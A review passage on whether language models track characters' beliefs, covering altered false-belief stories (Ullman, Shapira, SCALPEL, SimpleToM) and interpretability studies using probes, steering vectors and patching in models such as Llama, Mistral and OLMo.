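In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each and gave the altered versions to the November 2022 version of GPT-3, which had solved 90% of Kosinski's original tasks. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark then moves the cat to a box and leaves, and John comes back.

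The model completed two sentences for each story. One stated a belief, such as what Sam "believes" is in the bag or where John "thinks" the cat is. The other was about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, or where John will look. The table shows the probability the model assigned to the answer that was right in the original story, which is wrong in the altered stories.

| Story | Old answer after "believes" or "thinks" | Old answer after the other sentence |
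|---|---|---|
| Bag, original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 63% |
| Cat, original | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | 97% | 94% |
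| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The model still preferred the old answer in 15 of the 16 altered cases. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. For example, a machine that gets a hundred simple products right but cannot work out 213 × 261 would score 99%, but its one failure suggests that it memorised answers rather than learning to multiply.

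The probabilities also show that the model responded to some of the changes, though seldom by enough to switch its answer and so change the count of wrong answers. Making the bag transparent lowered the probability of the old answer from 82% to 36% after the sentence about what Sam loves eating, but only from 99% to 95% after "believes". In all eight altered stories, the old answer was more probable after the sentence with a verb of belief than after the other sentence. This fits the effect of "thinks" in the 192 passages, although the paired sentences here differ in more than the verb.

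The one success depended on spacing. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported a failure on the same story, and he traced the difference to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space made "chocolate" the more probable answer. Because such a small change can reverse the result, a single story is weak evidence for or against theory of mind.

### Better with testimony, worse with plain sight

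In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes to as many of Kosinski's 40 original stories as they could. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended hints from its owner. The full set, which included the originals and some true-belief versions, had 183 items, 110 about mislabelled containers and 73 about moved objects. Four OpenAI models chose their answers from a list.

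GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the original moved-object questions correctly, and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. But it got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object lay on top of them. Davinci-2, an older model, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with the object on top. Davinci-2 also did better on questions about the character who had moved the object, scoring 93.8% to GPT-4's 68.8%. Each of these percentages comes from a small number of stories.

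The right answer in every altered moved-object story is the object's real location, so an older model that named the real location more often would do better on these stories and worse on the originals, without tracking beliefs any better. GPT-4's scores on the original and transparent stories average about 49%, or chance. Its scores on the originals and the stories with testimony average about 90%. GPT-4's answers therefore reflected what the character had been told but not what the character could see, so it was not giving the false-belief answer every time.

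Over the whole set, GPT-4 did about as well as the older Davinci-2, answering 75% of the questions correctly compared with 76%. If a story counts only when every answer about it is right, GPT-4 scored 57% and Davinci-2 53%. On Kosinski's original tasks, which had no such changes, scores rose from 70% to 95% between the same two generations.

De Haan and colleagues tested models from 2025 on new stories patterned on Ullman's. Nearly all the models still failed the two stories in which the object is in plain view, but nearly all passed the one with a phone call.

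Shapira and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is what people choose to write down. People rarely report that a man looked for his cat where he could see it, so a model trained on human text may expect a more surprising continuation. This would explain why models do better with testimony only if stories about people hearing news are more common than stories about people seeing the obvious. That seems plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

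### Adding one piece of information at a time

A model can fail the transparent-container story at several points. It has to infer that people can see through the container, that someone who reads the label also looks at the container, and that someone who looks at it recognises what is inside. Then it has to use what the character now knows. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) wrote these steps into the story one at a time to see which ones restored the right answer.

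In one of the 14 scenarios, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each scenario 20 times. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container, nothing added | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 18.6% | 20.0% |
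| Anyone can see inside | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| ...and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |
| ...and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7% |
| ...and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27.1% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped, but both models still chose the label more often than the contents. When the story also said that she recognised what was inside, GPT-4 recovered almost completely, improving in every scenario except one where it was already perfect. With the same change, GPT-3.5 only reached about chance, so something else must have gone wrong as well.

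The last two rows are controls. Pi and colleagues used them to test whether GPT-4 had improved just because the text mentioned a mental state or because the extra words put more distance between the label and the answer. Neither fully explains the gain. But the last control also draws attention back to the label, and GPT-4 did worse with it than when Anna simply looked. So the fairer comparison is between the versions with results of 40.4% and 89.6%, which differ only in the words about recognising the contents.

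GPT-4, then, mainly failed to infer what a character knew from what she had looked at. When the text included what Anna knew, the model could usually infer what she liked. Kosinski's later results fit this, since his controls included a story in which Sam looks inside the bag, and GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks along with all their controls.

Whether this counts as a failure to reason about beliefs depends on how theory of mind is defined. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that working out what people know from what they can see is arguably a crucial part of it. The successful addition also comes close to telling the model what Anna believes, much as the human-written summaries did for SimToM. But the result does rule out the explanation that the model relied only on resemblance to Kosinski's original stories. The repaired stories resemble the originals no more closely than the failed ones do,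 so such a model should have failed them too.

### People fail some of these stories too

Neither Ullman nor Shapira and colleagues gave the altered stories to human participants. They judged the intended answers obvious. According to Pi and colleagues, Strachan and colleagues found that people also did relatively poorly on the transparent version of the mislabelled-container task. Readers assume that a label mentioned in a story matters, and may skim over the word "transparent". People have theory of mind, so a model's failure on an item that people also miss cannot show that the model lacks it.

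Even where people would succeed, the multiplication argument is weaker than it first seems. A pupil who can multiply may get the price of two gross of pencils wrong because she doesn't know that a gross is 144. Her mistake doesn't show that she memorised her earlier answers. Similarly, a model that cannot infer what is visible through plastic might still have solved the ordinary stories by tracking who was in the room. Hu and colleagues make this general point about extra demands, and the SCALPEL results are an example.

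The altered stories show that whatever method the models use works only on a narrow range of cases. Shapira and colleagues held that a model that fails any one theory-of-mind task lacks the ability in general, but that standard is too strict for judging gains. A model that got better at tracking absences and phone calls but stayed bad at tracking lines of sight would still have improved, to a limited extent, at tracking beliefs.

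### Knowing where the book is and who moved it

Simple questions about the same scene avoid much of this difficulty because they add no new objects or materials. To track Sean's belief about the book, a model presumably needs to know where the book started, where it ended up, who put it in the box and who moved it to the basket. For each of the 192 passages, Rivière and colleagues asked about these facts with four unfinished sentences and scored the models by log-odds.

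OLMo 2 13B learned to answer questions about an object's first and real locations earlier in pretraining than false-belief questions, and it ended up more accurate on the location questions. We would expect this order if reasoning about beliefs builds on tracking the scene. Shapira and colleagues had found a similar accuracy gap in Davinci-3 with 30 ToMi stories. It named the object's real location 100% of the time and its first location 97% of the time, but got only 62% of first-order and 25% of second-order belief questions right.

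The results for questions about people are less reassuring. OLMo 2 13B correctly named Anna as the person who moved the book, but it also tended to name her as the person who first put it in the box, when that was Sean. Rewording the two questions to match made no difference. A model that always answered "Anna" would also be right about the move and wrong about the first placement, so OLMo's correct answers about the move are poor evidence that it kept track of who did what. The location questions don't have this problem, because no single answer is right for both.

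The other test changed only the name in the last sentence. Anna moved the book, so she always knows that it is in the basket, whether or not Sean watched. Yet when the sentence began "Anna thinks", OLMo 2 13B gave the box a higher probability than the basket. It favoured the box more strongly when Sean had missed the move, although the sentence was about Anna.

Rivière and colleagues measured both effects with a regression. If the signs of the coefficients run in the direction their text describes, the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of the old location by about nine (2^3.19), and Sean's ignorance multiplied them by about two and a half (2^1.35). GPT-3 had made the same mistake with Ullman's story about Mark, and "thinks" made the mistake worse there too.

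Most of the smaller models favoured the correct location in this test. This doesn't show that they understood Anna's mind better, because a model that always names the book's real location would also be right every time. OLMo 2 13B no longer followed that rule, but it had not learned to apply its new rule to the right person.

The model's picture of the scene therefore seems partly coherent. It keeps the old and new locations apart, and its answers depend on whether someone missed the move, but it does not reliably attribute that ignorance to Sean. If the model tracked who saw what, it would keep the two characters separate. Its errors better fit a general expectation that someone in the story is mistaken, which would affect its answers about both characters. Rivière and colleagues tested only pretraining checkpoints, so the results do not show whether the model would separate the characters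 after later tuning.

### From what a character knows to what she does

The stories so far all resemble the classic tests. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses everyday situations instead. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. The story has no verbs like "sees" or "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can.

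Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? Language models wrote 3,600 such stories in ten kinds of setting, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three trained annotators all accepted. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage accuracy of 11 of the 21 models tested.

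| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
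| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Most of the models almost always answered that the character didn't know. They were much worse at predicting what she would do, and even worse at judging it. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models can infer what someone knows but fail to apply it. People showed a much smaller drop on a sample of 50 stories.

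The scores in the first column may overstate the models' ability. The character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always no. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 91.8%, well above the 62.1% of the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, which looks more like a habit of answering "no" than an understanding of what the character knows. The right answer to the third question is always that the action was reasonable, so a bias towards negative answers would raise the first score and lower the third. That bias could not explain the poor predictions of behaviour, though, and rewording the judgement question never brought any of three strong models above 30%. Testing the models on matching stories in which Mary does know about the mould would show how far the first-column scores reflect understanding.

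Models often predict and judge Mary's actions as if she knew about the mould, which is the opposite of their error in Ullman's stories, where they treated a character as ignorant when she could see the truth. A model would make both errors if it expected false beliefs mainly in stories that look like the classic tests, but not if it made one fixed assumption about what characters know. Gu and colleagues found some support for this explanation in their data. Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged behaviour somewhat better in the two settings with closed containers, which are the closest to the old mislabelled-container task, though their scores there were still low.

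### Reminders and hints

Gu and colleagues then tried several ways to help those three models. In one, they reminded the model of its own answer about what the character knew. In another, they asked it to think step by step. In a third, they also asked it to think carefully about what each person was or wasn't aware of.

| Model and question | No help | Step by step | Reminder | Step by step about awareness | Reminder and awareness prompt |
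|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 96.5 |

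The general prompt helped least with predicting behaviour, and one printed response shows why. In the story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning concluded that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, but didn't address whether he knew about the snake. With the prompt about awareness, the response included the fact that he didn't know the snake was there.

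The models could evidently use a character's ignorance once the text stated it. Ackerman's list of who knew what had the same effect in his game. But the help also indicates what to look for. Every character in SimpleToM is unaware, so a hint that makes a model more likely to assume ignorance would raise its scores even if the model never checked who could know what. A reminder can also lower a weaker model's score, as when Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.6% to 27.2% on the judgement questions.

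Reasoning training gives no steady improvement here. o1 scored 25 points lower than the earlier o1-preview on behaviour, and raising its reasoning effort added about one point. The newest model in the revised paper, GPT-5, dates from August 2025 and no longer represents the best systems. Ackerman's game, which included models from 2026, suggests a smaller gap when models can reason in writing, but it states events explicitly and requires little everyday inference.

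### Which gains have survived a change to the test

The evidence on size is mixed. Between the 8 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, scores on SimpleToM rose by about 20 points for predicting behaviour and fell by about 45 for judging it. OLMo 2 13B was the best of its family on the 192 passages in one study, but it fails the question about Anna's belief. The results from Ullman's kind of change don't show how size affects performance, because the 2023 and 2024 studies used it only on OpenAI models of undisclosed size.

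There has hardly been a fair test of instruction and preference tuning. The nearest comparison is again between Davinci-2 and Davinci-3, its upgrade with RLHF. On Shapira and colleagues' mixed set, accuracy rose from 76% to 79% on individual questions and from 53% to 61% on complete stories. On Kosinski's original tasks, Davinci-3 had scored 20 points higher than Davinci-2. A proper test would give altered stories to an open model such as OLMo 2 before tuning and after each stage of tuning.

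Prompts that point to what each character knows produce the largest gains on SimpleToM, but those gains remain unconfirmed without stories about characters who do know the key fact. Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on standard stories and a few everyday questions. A transparent container would be a hard case for SimToM, because the model has to decide what a character can see before it can filter the story.

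Claude did better with reasoning than without on de Haan and colleagues' seven altered stories, which is some evidence that reasoning helps. However, the gain did not extend to cases where objects were in plain view.

A model trained directly on a theory-of-mind benchmark has passed one larger test of this kind. After Zhong and colleagues trained it using reinforcement learning with written reasoning, it usually changed its answer when a rewritten story reversed the relevant fact. But the rewrites stayed close to the benchmark it was trained on, and did not require it to work out what someone could see through glass or what a shopper could not know about a sealed can.

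## What the models represent internally about beliefs

Testing a model on altered stories shows where its method fails, but not what the method is. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while it reads a story, and change them to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a belief from the activations

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Parts of each layer called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers at the last token can reflect the whole story.

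Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in models' internal activations using stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk to each version and labeled whether it was true from Noor's point of view and whether it was actually true.

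| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains... | True for Noor? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | oat milk | Yes | No |

They ran the model on many such texts, saved the activations at the last token, and trained a probe to predict one of the labels:

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · x + b)

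Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best fit the labels. If the probe also does well on new stories, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label.

Because the probe is so simple, it can help show whether the model itself has combined two facts: whether the statement matches reality and whether Noor saw the swap. Whether the statement matches her belief depends on both, because seeing the swap makes "almond" right and "oat" wrong. If the activations recorded the two facts only separately, a weighted sum of them could classify at most three of the four rows correctly, or 75%. If the probe does clearly better than that, the model has probably combined them.

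It may have done so without representing Noor's mind, though. BigToM states whether she saw the swap, so the model could have linked "sees" with the new milk and "does not see" with the old milk.

### From a readable belief to one the model uses

A probe may detect a belief that has no effect on the model's answer, just as it might recover a story's length even if the length doesn't affect what the model says about Noor. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the model may represent it at another token or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

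To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can steer it by adding a direction to its activations. They can also use patching, which means running the model on two texts and copying some activations from one run into the other. If the copied activations carry Noor's belief, the answer should change to match that belief. Both methods need controls, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

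*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. The paper concerns a model's own beliefs about the world, but the conditions also suit beliefs that a model attributes to a character. Probes test accuracy, and interventions test use. To satisfy coherence, a model that represents Noor as believing the pitcher contains oat milk should not also represent her as believing it contains only almond milk. To satisfy uniformity, the direction that encodes her belief about the milk should also encode Sean's belief about a book.

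### Steering two 7-billion-parameter models

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. For many heads, the probe could predict whether the statement was actually true. For most heads, it predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but for a group in the middle layers, accuracy exceeded 80%. They also trained probes to predict both labels at once.

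They then steered the most informative heads and had the model answer ordinary two-option questions about what the character believes. They did the same with DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The table shows false-belief, true-belief and balanced accuracy, in that order, as percentages.

| Direction | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33 / 95 / 64.0 | 47 / 73 / 60.0 |
| Random | 33 / 97 / 65.0 | 49 / 72 / 60.5 |
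| Toward "true for the character" | 30 / 96 / 63.0 | 50 / 73 / 61.5 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 49 / 84 / 66.5 | 46 / 65 / 55.5 |
| Toward "true for the character but false in fact" | 66 / 85 / 75.5 | 74 / 63 / 68.5 |

Random directions made almost no difference, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the last direction's effect. The direction for the character's belief alone also did almost nothing, even though the probes had read that belief with over 80% accuracy in Mistral's best heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may have overpowered this direction.

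The direction that worked describes a false belief, so, as expected, it raised false-belief scores and lowered true-belief scores. Some of the true-belief losses came from responses in an invalid format. Balanced accuracy still rose in both models. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58% in Mistral but only from 37% to 38% in DeepSeek.

A general push toward false-belief answers could produce part of this gain, just as a shift in OLMo 2's default location could raise its balanced accuracy. The transfer tests make this more likely. Zhu and colleagues applied the direction found with belief questions to two other tasks, predicting what a character will do and inferring a belief from an action. Balanced accuracy on predicting actions rose by about four points in each model. On inferring beliefs from actions, Mistral gained 16 points on false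 beliefs and lost 18 on true ones, while DeepSeek gained seven and lost seven.

Zhu and colleagues think the transfer suggests that these directions may serve as general representations of belief. The results for predicting actions give this some support, but the results for inferring beliefs look like a change in the default answer.

They also traced which words in the story most affected the activations along these directions. These words were about the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A model would need most of these details to work out the belief, but BigToM's short stories contain little else, so this is only modest evidence.

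### Probe accuracy by model size and tuning

Those two models were the same size, and both were tuned. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story and statement to compare 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families, including base and tuned versions. It probed the residual stream at every layer, on the last token of each text.

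Model size had little effect on how accurately probes detected whether the statement was true. Accuracy reached 95% even for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and approached 100% in earlier layers for larger models. Probes detected the character's belief less accurately, and their accuracy rose only in the middle layers. The best probes generally improved with model size, but accuracy reached about 80% for Llama 2 13B and only about 60% for Pythia 12B, despite their similar size.

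Bortoletto and colleagues think training text probably explains the gap between these two models, since Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. This agrees with Pythia's answers, which stayed at chance at every size. For the base models in both families, each doubling in size raised probe accuracy by roughly the same amount.

Tuning made a large difference in the smaller models. The paper reports improvements of up to 29% for Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and up to 26% for Pythia 6.9B after supervised fine-tuning alone. The tuned Llama model surpassed the 13B base model, and the tuned Pythia model matched the 12B base model. Tuning added little in Llama 2 70B.

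The "up to" figures probably overstate the typical gain. If tuning raised Pythia 6.9B to about 60%, the level of the 12B model, a gain of 26 percentage points would mean the base model started at about 34%, far below chance. The figure may instead be a relative increase or the largest difference at any single layer. The comparison with larger base models is easier to interpret.

These probes don't depend on the model's answer, so a better answering style cannot directly explain the improvement. The improvement is the most direct evidence so far that tuning changes what a model represents as well as how it responds.

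### What the controls rule out

The probes for the largest model had up to 16,385 parameters, enough to fit accidental patterns. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. These scored at chance, while probes trained on the real labels did well in the Llama models. Pythia's accuracy was too low for the comparison to be very informative.

They also reduced the activations to between 2 and 1,000 main directions of variation before training the probes. With this much smaller input, the probes generally recovered most of their original accuracy, so the information is concentrated in a small part of the activations.

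Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the representations are structured and not a by-product of spurious correlations, but their controls support a narrower conclusion. Shuffling the labels shows that a probe cannot succeed just by memorising examples, but it also removes any link between the labels and the wording. If a model had learned only to match "does not see" with the old milk, the probe would still succeed on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, as it did here.

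The researchers also changed the text in four ways that left the character's actual belief the same:

| Change | Effect on reading the character's belief in Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower accuracy |
| A second statement taken from an unrelated story | Lower accuracy in all models |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Generally lower accuracy |
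| A sentence giving the character's initial belief | Higher accuracy |

They had expected the note about time to help, since a statement can be true at the start of a story and false at the end. But only the sentence "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" helped, and it contains almost the same words as one of the statements. Whether the statement was actually true was still easy to read, with about 95% accuracy even when there was an unrelated statement. So the models kept a stable record of the situation but a much less stable one of what the character believed about it.

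### Adding the same vector to every story

Bortoletto and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers with contrastive activation addition. This method takes pairs of completions for the same story, such as a true and a false statement of the character's belief. It subtracts the activations for the unwanted completion from those for the wanted one, and averages the differences:

steering vector = average of (activations with wanted completion − activations with unwanted completion)

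They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it while the model processed the answer. The table shows percent accuracy on belief questions before and after.

| Llama 2 model | False belief | True belief | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 44 → 71 | 44 → 66 | 44 → 68.5 |
| 7B chat | 56 → 72 | 56 → 70 | 56 → 71 |
| 13B base | 44 → 88 | 52 → 85 | 48 → 86.5 |
| 13B chat | 56 → 94 | 84 → 97 | 70 → 95.5 |
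| 70B base | 87 → 97 | 90 → 99 | 88.5 → 98 |

This vector raised accuracy in both conditions, unlike the direction in Zhu and colleagues' study. It also transferred better. The 13B base model's accuracy at inferring beliefs from actions rose from 49% to 92% on false beliefs and from 46% to 75% on true ones.

The steering vector is the same for every story, so it contains no information about whether Noor saw the swap. To answer correctly in both conditions, the 13B base model must already have extracted that fact from the text. The model scored no better than chance without steering, but with steering it outscored the unsteered chat model. Some of the gain from tuning may therefore come from using information that the base model already has.

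What the vector does is less certain. Bortoletto and colleagues describe it as the direction of taking another agent's perspective. But the wanted completions are also the correct ones, so the vector might encourage correct answers of any kind. Such a general effect could have helped the 7B base model, which got both versions right for 44% of the stories and both wrong for the rest. It would get those results if it always chose the same option letter and the right letter never changed between versions. Applying the vector to questions about where an object really is would help separate the two explanations. If it improved those answers as much, it would not be specific to perspective-taking.

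### How Llama 3 retrieves the right drink

Steering can show that a direction affects a model's answer without showing the steps the model takes from the story to that answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to reconstruct those steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container, and told the model to answer "unknown" if a character would not know a container's contents.

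Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in these steps:

| Where in the text | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Names, containers and drinks | Labels each as the first or second of its kind |
| "coffee" | Stores the labels of Carla and the cup (second character, second container) together with the drink's own label (second drink) |
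| End of the question | Brings in copies of the labels of Carla and the cup |
| End of the question | Matches them with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink" |
| End of the question | Uses "second drink" to return to the word "coffee" and retrieve it as the answer |

Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The model places the same label beside information it may use later and at the position where it uses that information. An attention head at that later position finds the matching label and retrieves the information beside it. In the table, a binding lookback retrieves the drink's label and an answer lookback retrieves the drink.

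This arrangement makes sense for a model that reads from left to right. The text about the coffee comes before any question, which could be about Carla, Bob or the cup. The model can store the labels with the drink and use the relevant ones when a question appears.

### Copying a pointer instead of a word

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with patching. They paired the story with another in which the characters and containers appear in the reverse order and the drinks are different. The right answer is "coffee" for the original, its second drink, and "tea" for the other story, its first drink. They copied the activations at the very end of the prompt from the model's run on the tea story into its run on the original.

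If the activations already contained the answer as a word, copying them should make the model output "tea". It did so when the researchers copied activations from after layer 56. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either story. The copied activations evidently encoded that the first drink should be retrieved, and the model retrieved the first drink from the story it was reading.

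In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels stored at the two drinks. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 also changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Each experiment used 80 cases. These results are much stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than a successful probe would be, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a particular wrong answer and then produced it.

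### Adding what one character can see

So far, the characters know only about their own actions. In other versions, the text also states that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still shouldn't know about the beer.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another label, a visibility ID, which records who observes whom. When the question is about Bob, the model uses this ID to look back to information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows, a process they call the visibility lookback. This is closer to what belief tracking requires than the binding lookback is, because the answer depends on the relation between two characters.

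Prakash and colleagues see strong evidence that the model tracks beliefs systematically. Its mechanism is more systematic than recognising a familiar plot, but much of it is not specific to beliefs. The binding and answer lookbacks would be just as useful for answering a question about what Carla put in the cup, and Prakash and colleagues think the lookback pattern is fundamental to reasoning about text in general.

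The stories also avoid some of the difficulties of a false-belief task. A character who sees nothing doesn't know what the other container holds, but has no false belief about it. The text also states who can observe whom, so the model doesn't have to infer what is visible through a transparent bag or notice that someone was in the kitchen. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also applies to BigToM, which includes false beliefs but still states what the character noticed.

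They analysed only cases that the model answered correctly, and they chose three tuned models that did well on the task, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The results therefore show how a model can reach a correct answer, but not whether size or tuning created the mechanism. Tracing the same lookbacks through the checkpoints of an open model would address that question. OLMo 2 13B would be an interesting case because it confused Anna's belief with Sean's, which a model that reliably matched labels to characters should not do.

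The lookback account also makes it harder to interpret the gains from tuning that Bortoletto and colleagues found with probes. Their texts ended in a statement about the milk, with no question about Noor. If models retrieve what a character knows only after a question, a base model may not have brought Noor's perspective to the last token. A tuned model might be more likely to assess the statement immediately. Probe accuracy would then rise even if both models had stored the same information earlier in the text. Probing at the tokens where the model stores the information, as well as at the end, would help show whether tuning improves what the model stores or makes the model retrieve it sooner.

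### The direction of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used steering to study the opposite possibility, that wording drives the answer. In their behavioural tests, the word "thinks" made false-belief answers more likely, whatever the character saw. They tested whether a direction in the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct could produce the same effect without changing the text.

They paired passages ending in "Sean thinks the book is in the" with the same passages ending in "Sean goes to get the book from the". They subtracted the last-token activations for the "goes to get" passages from those for the "thinks" passages to obtain a "think" vector. They built the vector for each of the 12 stories from the other 11, so that no story was tested with a vector derived from it.

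Adding the vector should make the model respond to an action as it would to "thinks", and subtracting it should do the reverse. Among the layers tested (8 to 16), the effects were strongest at layers 10 to 12. The table shows how accuracy changed at those layers.

| Passage | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action | Rose | Fell |
| False belief, "thinks" | Fell | Fell |
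| True belief, action | Fell | Rose |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Rose |

In passages with an action, adding the vector improved the model's performance when Sean was mistaken and worsened it when he was right, as would be expected if the vector pushed the model toward the book's original place in both cases. Subtracting it improved performance on both kinds of true-belief passage and worsened it on both kinds of false-belief passage. The vector changed how readily the model attributed a false belief without changing its ability to tell when a belief was false.

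The exception is false-belief passages with "thinks", where adding the vector should have made a right answer even more likely, but accuracy fell. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that the model was already at its ceiling there and that a redundant addition may have disrupted it. If so, disruption may also account for some of the drops elsewhere, though it is a poor explanation for the improvements. They compared the steered model with the unsteered one. Comparing it with a model steered in a random direction, as Zhu and colleagues did, would show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the activations.

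The vector may also contain more than the meaning of "thinks", because the paired sentences differ in other ways, such as "in the" versus "from the". As a further check, Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest asking steered models factual questions about the same passages.

The experiment shows that something associated with the wording can raise a false-belief score while lowering the matching true-belief score. The paper's abstract calls the vector "the causal driver" of the behaviour, which is too strong if it means the only cause, because the vector cannot explain why answers to passages with the same last sentence differ according to what Sean saw.

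Zhu and colleagues' direction for "true for the character but false in fact" had a similar effect on answers, so it might partly be the same as the "think" direction, a general expectation that a character is mistaken. The vectors cannot be compared directly because the two studies used different models. Extracting both from one model would show whether they point the same way.

### Damaging a small part of the network

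Another way to test whether a model uses its internal representations of beliefs is to alter a few of its parameters and see which abilities suffer. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues isolated subnetworks that seem to specialise in false-belief reasoning.

Such a subnetwork would count as specific to beliefs only if damaging it lowered scores on belief questions much more than on other questions about the same stories. Going by the lookback results, damage to the part that matches labels would stop a model from working out what Carla believes, but also from reporting what she put in the cup. Testing only false-belief questions would miss the second effect and make the damage look specific to beliefs. Further controls would be to alter the same number of randomly chosen parameters, and to test the damaged model on grammar and on longer texts that involve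 no beliefs.

### Before and after reasoning training

None of these studies measured belief representations before and after reasoning training. De Haan and colleagues think the training mainly makes models more reliable, but their only evidence for this is the models' answers.

OLMo 3 would suit this comparison because it has base, instruct and reasoning versions and published training data. Researchers could give each version the same stories and probe its activations before it writes any reasoning. If the reasoning version gave better final answers but the character's belief was no easier to decode at that stage, the gain would probably come from the written steps. If the belief had become easier to decode, and patching its representation changed the answer, the training would have improved how the model tracks beliefs.

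Once a model has written "Sean was in the kitchen, so he thinks the book is still in the box", a probe can recover Sean's belief from that sentence, so high accuracy is weak evidence of what the model had worked out beforehand.

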